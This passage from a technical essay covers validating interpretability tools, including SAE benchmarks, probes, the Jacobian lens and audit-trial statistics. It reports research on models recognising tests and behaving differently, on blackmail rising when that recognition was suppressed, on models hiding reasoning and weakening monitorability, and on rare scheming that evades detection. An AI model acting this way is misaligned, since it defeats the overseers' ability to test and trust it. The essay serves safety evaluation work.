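|---|---|---|
| Human ratings and prediction tests | No, unless reviewers see an explanation with the flag | Nobody has to understand the score |
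| Syntactic tests | No | Grammar says little about harmful requests |
| Causal interventions | No | A side effect of harmful content is a good enough signal while the correlation lasts |
| Random weights and arbitrary labels | No | It doesn't matter whether the model or the probe does the work |
| Automated audits | No | No investigator uses the output |
| Comparison with a text classifier | Yes | It shows whether reading activations is worthwhile |
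| New seeds, wordings and datasets | Yes | Real traffic will differ from the training data |
| Planted behaviour | Yes, if real cases are too rare | Otherwise nobody can measure detection |

A developer who skips the causal tests has to keep measuring the probe's performance, because it is hard to predict which change in traffic will break a probe if nobody knows what it responds to. Random checks of unflagged traffic won't find many misses. In the first example, only about one unflagged request in 99,000 is harmful. The developer can instead send known attacks through the live system at regular intervals and count how many it catches.

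The exemptions also stop applying when someone treats a flag as more than a correlation. A reliable detector is enough to support the claim "This conversation needs review," but claiming "The model intended to deceive the user" requires evidence about the model's beliefs and about what caused the answer.

### Evidence from inside the model before a release

Developers deciding whether to release a model want to know why it behaved well in tests. This question became pressing with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised when it was being tested (Fortune, 2025) and might have behaved well only for that reason.

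Anthropic's researchers looked for internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to test scenarios seeming artificial. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, these features were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed the features by steering and repeated the tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the effects on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and on longer conversations with an auditor.

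Suppressing the features made the model mention being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. This experiment produced the 8% figure discussed earlier. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests had become more prominent inside the model during training and influenced some of its behaviour, even when the model didn't mention being tested.

The drop in mentions shows that the steering changed what the model wrote about tests, but the model might still have recognised them without saying so. Transformer also reports a behavioural check in which, with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. This supports the claim that the new model is no worse than its predecessors, but it doesn't establish that the remaining misbehaviour is acceptable or that the steering removed only the recognition of tests.

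In *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made an argument that doesn't depend on steering. He noted that the model had also improved in situations that looked the same as real use, so it couldn't have known it was being tested. A LessWrong commenter on the post replied that a scheming model would misbehave only very rarely, when confident it would escape detection. Both points seem right, so the improvement is good evidence about common faults such as flattery but weak evidence about rare, deliberate sabotage.

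The release decision also depended on what the model could do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capability thresholds, and Mowshowitz notes that Sonnet 4.5 was well below the thresholds for the next level. The steering results helped Anthropic interpret its alignment tests, but they couldn't replace the capability tests.

Anthropic has continued to use evidence from model internals, for example when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders. *Section 4b: Alignment Assessment*, which summarises part of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, lists analyses of the model's internals alongside behavioural tests.

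Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (June 30, 2026) rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. It also reports that Sonnet 5 is less capable than Anthropic's strongest models. A risk rating like this combines many sources of evidence, so it shouldn't count as validation of any one interpretability method.

Before relying on a steering result in a release decision, the developer should add the control with unrelated vectors described earlier and repeat the experiment with vectors made from differently worded prompts. It would also help to try the procedure on a model trained to behave well only when it recognises a test. If suppressing that recognition doesn't bring out the bad behaviour in that model, finding no misbehaviour in the model awaiting release is only weak evidence that it will behave well outside tests.

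## Whether test scores predict practical usefulness

Testers use most of the scores described so far because the outcome they care about takes too much work to measure every time. A language model can score an SAE's labels without human help, but finding out whether the SAE helps auditors takes many audits. The score is a good substitute only if methods that score higher also work better in use. Earlier examples were discouraging. The accuracy of syntactic probes barely predicted how well models handle grammar, and some tools with informative output did not help an auditing agent. Few studies have measured both a standard score and a practical outcome.

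### SAE labels and steering

A rank correlation measures how far two scores put the same items in the same order. Kendall's version compares items two at a time. A pair is ranked alike if the item with the higher value on one score also has the higher value on the other. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked alike} - \text{pairs ranked oppositely}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose SAEs A, B and C have label scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and steering scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15. A ranks above B and above C on both scores, but B and C switch order. Two pairs therefore match and one doesn't, so $\tau = (2-1)/3 = 0.33$. $\tau$ is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

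In their 2025 study of SAEs, mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's label score with its AxBench steering score, which combines ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency. Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.298. The share of pairs ranked alike is

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2} = \frac{1.298}{2} \approx 0.65,$$

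or about 2,600 of the 4,005 pairs, where tossing a coin would get half. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.159 to 0.419, which corresponds to 58% to 71% of pairs.

The strength of the link depends on which SAEs are compared. For Qwen 2.5 3B, 73% of SAE pairs had the same order on both scores, but for Gemma 2 2B only 61% did. The share was 77% among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and 39% among those with about 520. Each sparsity level has only 15 SAEs, so chance could produce a share from about 31% to 69%. Of the results for the six sparsity levels, only the 77% clearly differs from chance.

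Many SAE features have little effect on what a model writes, whatever their labels. Wang and colleagues next selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's next-token probabilities. This at least doubled the average steering score on all three models. On Gemma 2 2B, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328. Part of the gain may come from the selection procedure, since they tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

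Their abstract reports that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness disappears after this feature selection. This claim rests on a $\tau$ of −0.069 between label scores and the percentage by which selection improved each SAE. But a large percentage gain doesn't imply good steering. An SAE whose steering score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100% but steers better. The result shows that good labels don't predict how much an SAE benefits from feature selection, but whether they predict how well the selected features steer remains open.

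### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Earlier researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers where a model stores a fact, then edited the weights in those layers to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better where tracing locates the fact.

In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers that probability to 0.001. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring the original activations in a few neighbouring layers.

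Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They also used the editing method ROME to make the model give a false answer to each prompt, editing one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

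These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. On average, edits achieved 99% of the possible rise at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to predict. The practical conclusion is safer, because picking a layer by tracing gains nothing if most other layers work just as well. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

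*Does Localization Inform Editing?* also tested an editing task that resembled tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing effects did predict success on this task, although always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing effects to choose the layer. A test score may therefore predict success on a task that closely resembles the test but not on the task people care about.

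The broader question remains open even though methods have improved. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested.

### Benchmarks for SAEs

SAE researchers long compared designs by how accurately each rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) added tests closer to possible uses, such as whether switching off a few features removes a bias from a classifier. Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange features in nested levels, were much better than other designs at separating concepts, but a researcher who chose by reconstruction alone would have rejected them because they rebuilt activations slightly less accurately.

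When Google DeepMind's team turned away from reconstruction scores in 2025, it cited the failed SAE probes described earlier and poor results in unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. Later work has found better results for SAEs, at least for steering. Wang and colleagues' selection method is one example, and the supervised selection described earlier brought SAEs close to the performance of a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. SAEs can therefore be more useful than the first comparisons suggested, but in both cases the researchers had to choose features specifically for steering, and a high standard score did not show in advance which features would work.

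The benchmark scores themselves vary in quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. From the spread, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs must score before a single run of each can tell them apart:

| Test | What it measures | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
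| sae-probes, 5 features | How well a few features identify a concept, over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated labels | How well labels predict when features are active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, cause score | Whether edits change the intended attribute | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | Whether switching off features removes a bias | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether switching off features affects one class and spares others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

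On the last test, two SAEs must differ by almost the whole average score.

A test can also give repeatable scores that rank SAEs incorrectly. When Chanin scored SAEs at intervals during training, their scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation with 500 features got worse over time. By those scores, an untrained SAE would be better than a finished one. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, then measured how many of the directions each SAE had recovered. With many features switched off, SAEs that scored better on spurious correlation removal had recovered the directions less well. Chanin advises against using either test and considers sae-probes the most reliable of those examined, though even sae-probes did not reliably separate variants of the same design.

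Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, instead used a theoretical prediction as the standard. They prove that requiring features to be less polysemantic, meaning that each mixes fewer concepts, never improves the best achievable tradeoff between the number of active features and reconstruction error. Often the SAE must use more active features or accept a larger error.

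They then compared pairs of real SAEs in which one was at least as good as the other on both sparsity and reconstruction, and better on at least one. By their criterion, the better SAE should have more mixed features. For one SAE design trained on Gemma, the automated label score gave the opposite order in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from random scores. None of the nine metrics clearly followed the prediction, and even the best, sparse probing, gave the opposite order in 35% of pairs.

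This is weaker evidence against the metrics than it seems. The theorem concerns the best SAE attainable under each limit, but the test compares trained SAEs, which may not be the best attainable. An SAE that uses more features and still reconstructs worse may be a worse SAE with worse features. If so, the test counts a label score that correctly reflects this as an error. Mencattini and colleagues present their criterion as a necessary condition derived under simplified assumptions, and they did not measure any practical outcome.

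### When the SAE differs from the model

All these scores describe the SAE, but an auditor wants to know about the target model. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem, where a proxy is a simpler model that stands in for the target, such as an SAE or a network built to imitate one of the target's layers. Even if the proxy gives the same outputs as the target, it may contain features and circuits that the target lacks.

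The reverse case, in which researchers search the proxy for a deception circuit and find none, is more dangerous because the target may still have one. Barez and colleagues argue that researchers can safely conclude only that the search found no such circuit in the proxy. A higher label score doesn't help, because it shows only that people or models can describe the features the proxy has.

One proposal is to apply interchange interventions to both the proxy and the target. If swapping a feature's value changes the proxy's output differently from how the corresponding edit changes the target's, the proxy has the wrong mechanism. Researchers could also train proxies to pass this test. Alternatively, they could look for a mathematical limit on how much the two computations can differ at a given reconstruction error. Such a limit would let them draw definite conclusions about the target from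 a reconstruction score, which they cannot do now.

### Standard metrics and human judgement

Two studies from 2026 compared automated metrics with people's reactions to explanations. Both used models that make predictions from tables of data, so their results may not carry over to language models.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. A feature's share is its average effect on the output when it is added to different combinations of the others. To calculate this, researchers must choose what replaces a missing feature, such as zero, the average or a value drawn from the data. The study compared eight such choices.

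Thirty-seven participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with a model's risk score and either one of these explanations or none. Across 3,735 reviews, they decided whether each case was risky and rated their confidence. When shown an explanation, they also rated its clarity.

None of the eight variants reliably made decisions more accurate. Three clearly raised confidence, and the largest increase multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. An explanation that makes analysts more confident but not more accurate could lead them to accept a model's mistakes.

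The standard metrics predicted clarity poorly. One common test removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The variant that replaced missing features with zero did best on this test, yet participants rated its explanations the least clear. Another variant was best at concentrating importance on a few features and at restoring the model's confidence when features were added back, but it also received low clarity ratings. Across individual cases, no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

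Because no variant improved accuracy, the study can't show whether the metrics would identify an explanation that does. The clarity results are harder to dismiss, because participants found some variants clearer than others, and some of those they found confusing had the best scores.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics with human ratings of explanations that show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For example, a mushroom classed as poisonous might have been classed as edible if it had a different smell. On average, about 24 people rated each of 85 explanations for qualities such as plausibility and detail. The metrics included how many features changed and how typical the changed example was of its new class.

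Only the last of these metrics, the trust score, correlated significantly with the average rating over all explanations, at 0.307. The correlations for the other six were below 0.1 in absolute value. The results also depended on the dataset. Explanations whose changed features were more independent of one another had lower numerical ratings in the mushroom dataset and higher ones in the obesity dataset. In the heart disease dataset, no metric was significantly related to the ratings.

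Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is right only if they reversed the scale before the analysis. The contrast between the datasets holds either way.

Combining metrics did not help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with several prediction methods, and on average each method predicted ratings less accurately than using the average rating for every explanation. But each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, which is very few for fitting a model with up to seven inputs. The researchers calculated that they had a good chance of detecting a correlation within one dataset only if it was at least 0.5. The study therefore counts against the idea that any of these metrics could replace human ratings, but it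 can't rule out moderate correlations.

### What can hide a stronger link

A weak correlation doesn't always mean that a score is useless, because a narrow range of candidates, noisy measurements and unreliable judges can all make a real link look weaker.

The effect of a narrow range is easy to calculate. Let $r$ be the ordinary correlation over a wide range of methods, and $k$ the spread of scores in a narrower group divided by the spread in the wide one. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation in the narrower group is

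$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.7$ and a third of the original spread, $r'$ is only 0.31. Chanin's results show a similar pattern among benchmark scores. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for SAEs with very different designs and 0.08 for close variants of one design. On several tests, a different close variant scored best with each of three training seeds.

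A tester shouldn't simply correct for this, because the lower figure is the right one for choosing between close variants. It shows how well the score separates them. The higher figure matters for deciding whether to try a new design at all.

Noise has a separate effect. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the share of their variation that isn't noise, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

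With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.38.

For Wang and colleagues' SAEs, a $\tau$ of 0.298 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about $\sin(0.298\,\pi/2) = 0.45$ if the scores are normally distributed. For the true correlation to be 0.9, the reliabilities of the label and steering scores would have to multiply to 0.25. Chanin found that label scores vary little when a tester repeats the test on the same SAE, so most of the noise would have to be in the steering scores. That is possible because most SAE features steer badly and the average scores are close to the bottom of the scale. But testers would then need a better measure of steering before validating anything against it.

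Random errors by a model judge lower a correlation, while a preference that affects both scores can raise it. A judge may also score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) used stored results for 500 GPT-2 Small features to examine the test described earlier, in which a model judges whether marked words in a text fit a feature's label.

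The software had cut most of the texts so that the feature was strongest at the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked got 97.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the label. Chen had to reconstruct some of the marks from the software's code. If the positions of those marks in the negative examples were random, the rule would score 88.0%, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear.

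The judges may not use this shortcut, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. A separate scoring model also ranked features fairly similarly on the stored texts and on texts cut at random points (rank correlation 0.73). Chen recommends reporting each score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation. This flaw can't explain the weak link between labels and steering, because Wang and colleagues' label scores came from SAEBench, which shows its texts without marks.

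### Validating a cheap score against a costly outcome

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, propose "task-grounded objective evaluation", in which researchers hypothesize that a higher score on an automated metric means people perform better on a specific task. They test this hypothesis with people, and if it holds, they can use the metric for that task and run fewer human studies.

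In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only 35.3% used quantitative metrics. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that people ignore the metrics because nobody has shown that they matter in practice. Convenience may also play a part, since 52.9% chose their method for its ease of implementation or documentation.

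The proposal leaves the statistics to the tester. The same approach works when a model does the task, as in the case of a team that wants to use label scores to choose an SAE for its auditing agent:

1. **Fix the decision and the outcome.** Here the outcome could be the share of planted behaviours that the agent finds with each SAE.
2. **Collect realistic candidates.** Adding a few terrible SAEs would raise the correlation without making the real choice any easier.
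3. **Repeat both measurements on some candidates.** If the agent's success varies as much between repeated audits of one SAE as it does between SAEs, the team needs more audits per SAE.
4. **Measure the outcome without looking at the cheap scores.** If a model judges either one, people should check a sample of its judgements.
5. **Calculate the rank correlation separately for each target model and SAE design.** Pooling them can create a correlation that comes only from differences between the groups. The team should also check whether something simpler, such as the number of active features, predicts the outcome as well.
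6. **Work out what choosing by score would have cost.** Suppose the agent finds 42% of behaviours with the top-scoring SAE, 50% with the best one and 35% on average. Choosing by score then loses 8 points compared with the best choice but gains 7 over a random one.
7. **Try the score on new behaviours and new SAEs.** The counterfactual study shows how easily a relationship can change from one dataset to another.

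The number of candidates matters more than the number of audits for each. If two scores are unrelated, the standard deviation of $\tau$ over $n$ candidates is

$$\sigma_\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}.$$

With 10 candidates, $\tau$ has to reach about 0.49 to be statistically significant, which means the two rankings must order roughly three quarters of pairs the same way. With 30 candidates, 0.25 is enough.

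How strong the correlation needs to be depends on how the team uses the score. Suppose a team has 30 SAEs, can audit with only 10 of them, and has a label score that correlates with the outcome as strongly as in Wang and colleagues' study. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the 10 SAEs with the highest scores will include the best one about 70% of the time, compared with 33% for a random 10. The label score is therefore useful for making the shortlist, but not for choosing between two finalists, because the worse one would have the higher score about a third of the time.

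## Which tests to repeat when the model changes, with a worked plan

A validation result describes one version of one model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Teams usually can't rerun every test after every update, so they need to know which results a given change is likely to invalidate.

### What carries over and what doesn't

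After further training, a circuit's algorithm tends to change less than the components that carry it out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm stayed the same even when different attention heads took over its steps, and similar algorithms appeared in models of different sizes. The circuits fluctuated in size during training and were larger in larger models. A team can therefore keep the old algorithm as a hypothesis, but it has to identify the heads and measure necessity and sufficiency again.

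SAEs trained on a base model often still work on its chat version. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base-model SAEs reconstructed the chat model's activations well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first Gemma 2B. In later work on a Qwen chat model, the same group found that SAEs trained on general web text captured the refusal direction poorly, while SAEs trained on chats did much better. After fine-tuning, the tester should measure reconstruction on the new model's own conversations, then recheck the labels of the features the team relies on.

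A new model family is riskier, as Szablewski and colleagues showed by comparing OLMo and Gemma models. Sheshadri and colleagues released a Qwen 3 14B version of each AuditBench behaviour, so a team can check whether a tool's advantage on Llama holds on a second family. Transformers may also be replaced, and Barez and colleagues list transfer to other architectures among the field's open problems. A probe could still be used on a model without attention because it needs only a vector to read, but a circuit made of attention heads would have no counterpart there.

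Training for long reasoning breaks methods built for single-token answers. Activation patching usually measures a change in the next word's score. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and a patch at word 50 changes everything it writes afterwards. The tester has to let the model finish many times with and without the patch, and compare how often it reaches the answer:

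$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{patch}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{no patch}).$$

If the rates are near 50%, 100 completions per condition give a margin of error of ±14 points, and narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 770 per condition. Those completions test only one edit on one prompt, so patching every component this way is impractical. Keeping the written reasoning fixed and measuring only the final answer takes less compute, but it misses any effect that works by changing the reasoning.

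Testers have also used written reasoning as an answer key, for example to decide which of a model's statements are lies, but it is becoming a less complete one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

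Longer inputs are mainly a problem for detectors, such as the probes that missed nearly every attack in long prompts. Tool use brings in logs, code and error messages, which may look nothing like the text used to fit a lens or an SAE. It also makes realistic tests harder to build. OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model and has another language model simulate the tools' responses, but inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the environment is artificial.

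### The Jacobian lens and its working layers

A method can also need a new check when its formula stays the same. The Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens for the way representations change between layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute one matrix for each layer,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

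which measures how a small change to the activation at token $t$ moves the final layer's activations at that token and later ones. The average covers a thousand prompts resembling ordinary training text. To read an activation, they calculate

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before its output matrix. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

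A swapping experiment gives causal evidence that these directions matter. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split each concept's representation into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder, which held about 93% of the variance. Swapping the lens part for that of another concept put the new answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%.

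In Sonnet 4.5, the lens is informative only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones show little more than the model's next word. The same proportions in a 50-layer model would give layers 19 to 46, but a tester shouldn't assume them, because the boundaries are more gradual in some models. Two quick measurements help locate the range. One is how often the lens's top words include the model's next word, which jumps near the final layers. The other is whether the same word stays on top over neighbouring tokens, which is common only in the middle layers.

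Both measurements depend on the lens, so noise in the early layers could mean the lens fails there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a check without it, feeding the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions. Before the 38% mark, the activation roughly followed the proportions, and from there on it settled on one country or the other. This supports the lower boundary, though it doesn't rule out earlier content that the lens can't read.

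The standard lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its directions account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. A word missing from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept.

Results on other models are mixed so far. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main findings on two other Claude models, but *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller model. *JLence* reimplements the method for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models and checks the calculated matrices against direct numerical estimates. That check shows the code is right, but the swap experiment is still needed to test whether the words mean anything in a new model.

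### When the model recognises the test

A new model may also be better at recognising when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains that a model might hide abilities or behave unusually well in safety tests in order to be released or to avoid retraining. Evaluation awareness can also interfere with validating an interpretability method, because a target model that recognises an audit may not show its planted behaviour, and a white-box tool may detect that recognition instead of the behaviour.

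In an AISI test reported in December 2026, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (figure from 凤凰网; wider findings in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's own audits used readings of the model's internals to judge whether such awareness had shaped a choice, and found that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for evaluation awareness.

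A recent OpenAI study found that models behave worse when they know someone is watching. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real sessions.

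The gap may come from how the models interpreted the test's purpose. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for runs in which it guessed that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions. These groups weren't assigned at random, so the cases that led to a wrong guess may also have been harder. A tester could settle this by changing only the cues about the test's purpose. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave inaccurate estimates of how often each would fail.

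A test may stop being worth running once the model's awareness of being evaluated is high enough. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

With white-box access, researchers can measure the effect directly. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark" from Sonnet 4.5 in scenarios that tempt it to blackmail someone. The share of runs in which it called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, each removed direction has a word attached, so readers can judge the choice. But a direction for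 "fake" may also help the model reason about forged evidence or dishonesty, so researchers also need the control with unrelated vectors here. The 180 runs came from only six prompts, so the result is less certain than it would be with 180 different prompts.

Evaluation awareness is unlikely to affect grammar tests and most circuit tests, because the model has no obvious reason to choose a different verb when it suspects it is being tested. It is most likely to affect audits, deception probes and pre-release steering experiments.

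### What to rerun

The table is for a team that has a complete set of results for the previous model. Whatever the change, the team needs to run the null controls with each test it repeats.

| What changed | What may no longer hold | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data | SAE features and labels, probe thresholds | Reconstruction and labels on the new model's own text; error rates at the working threshold |
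| Larger model in the same family | Layer and head numbers, steering strength | The search for useful layers; circuit search with necessity and sufficiency; fluency of steered text |
| New architecture | The parts an explanation refers to | Everything, with syntactic tests as a cheap start |
| Training for long reasoning | Single-token measures, written reasoning as an answer key | Patching with completed answers; prediction tests; comparison with a monitor that reads the reasoning |
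| Longer inputs | Averages over tokens, false-alarm rates | Detection and false alarms at each length |
| Tool use | Lenses, SAEs and probes fitted to ordinary text | Tests on real agent transcripts, scored by task and not by step |
| Better recognition of tests | Results that depend on how the model behaves | Matched test and real cases; different cues about the test's purpose; suppression with controls |
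| New auditing agent | The uplift from each tool | The audit trial, even if the target is the same |

The last row is easy to forget. A stronger agent may make good use of a tool its predecessor ignored, or do so well without the tool that the tool adds nothing.

### A plan for one decision

Suppose a team audits chat models with an agent that already has good black-box tools, and wants to know whether to add the Jacobian lens.

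The team writes down its claim: "On models of this family, the share of audits in which the agent identifies the hidden behaviour is at least 5 percentage points higher when the agent can read the lens on prompts of its choice, at the same total cost and without more false accusations." Five points is the smallest gain the team thinks would justify the work of maintaining the tool. Because the claim is about usefulness to an agent, the team doesn't need to collect human ratings or show that the lens gives a complete account of the model.

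The team locates the useful layers in its own model and repeats the swap experiment there. As a control, it then runs the lens on a copy of the model with random weights. In this and later stages, it also uses two control readers, one that sees only the text and one that gets the lens output for a different target.

The screening test uses the 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues set aside for development, which cover six behaviours, and can be run within a few days. For each model, a language model reads the lens output and guesses the behaviour, without knowing whether the output comes from the right target. The test only has to remove hopeless versions, so the team continues if the language model guesses correctly on two or three more models with output from the right target than with output from the wrong one. A pass doesn't justify adopting the tool, because a tool that does well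 in this test may still not help an auditing agent (the tool-to-agent gap).

For the planted-behaviour test, the team now trains models from its own family, using several behaviours and at least three training methods. Szablewski and colleagues set a good standard. They kept the rate of a habit within 6 percentage points of a reference model's in nearly all versions, and the habit appeared in an average of only 0.14% of replies to unrelated prompts.

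The team tests the lens and the black-box methods on the same cases. Ten cases per model are enough for a first comparison, since Zhong and colleagues found that their ranking of methods was stable from 3 to 50 cases. If the lens beats the best black-box analysis for only one training method, the team stops, because the lens may be detecting a trace of that training method.

In the audit trial, the agent audits new targets whose behaviours nobody used while developing the tool. It does this under three conditions with the same cost limit: its usual tools, those tools plus the lens, and those tools plus lens output from a different target. Some targets are ordinary fine-tuned models with nothing to find, and the agent is allowed to report that it found nothing. Even if it makes no false accusations on 30 different harmless models, its true false-accusation rate could be almost 10%.

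### How many audits the trial needs

Suppose the agent succeeds in 35.5% of audits without the lens, as AuditBench's agent did with chat alone, and the team wants to detect a rise to 40.5%. With an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of a false positive, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.470}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

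independent audits. Repeated audits of one model aren't independent. If the agent always detects flattery, the second audit of a flattering model adds no information about other behaviours.

A tool can also help an agent identify one behaviour and make it worse at identifying another. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent Petri's conversations, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60. An average over two such behaviours is therefore little help in predicting the result for a third.

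If the same $J$ behaviours appear in both conditions, with $m$ audits of each behaviour per condition, the standard error of the average uplift is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2p(1-p)}{m}\right)},$$

where $\tau$ is how much the true uplift varies between behaviours and $p$ the typical success rate. The smallest uplift the trial can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors, and slightly more when there are few behaviours. With an assumed $\tau$ of 18 points:

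| Behaviours | Audits of each, per condition | Total per condition | Smallest detectable uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 64 | 896 | 14.9 points |
| 14 | 128 | 1,792 | 14.2 points |
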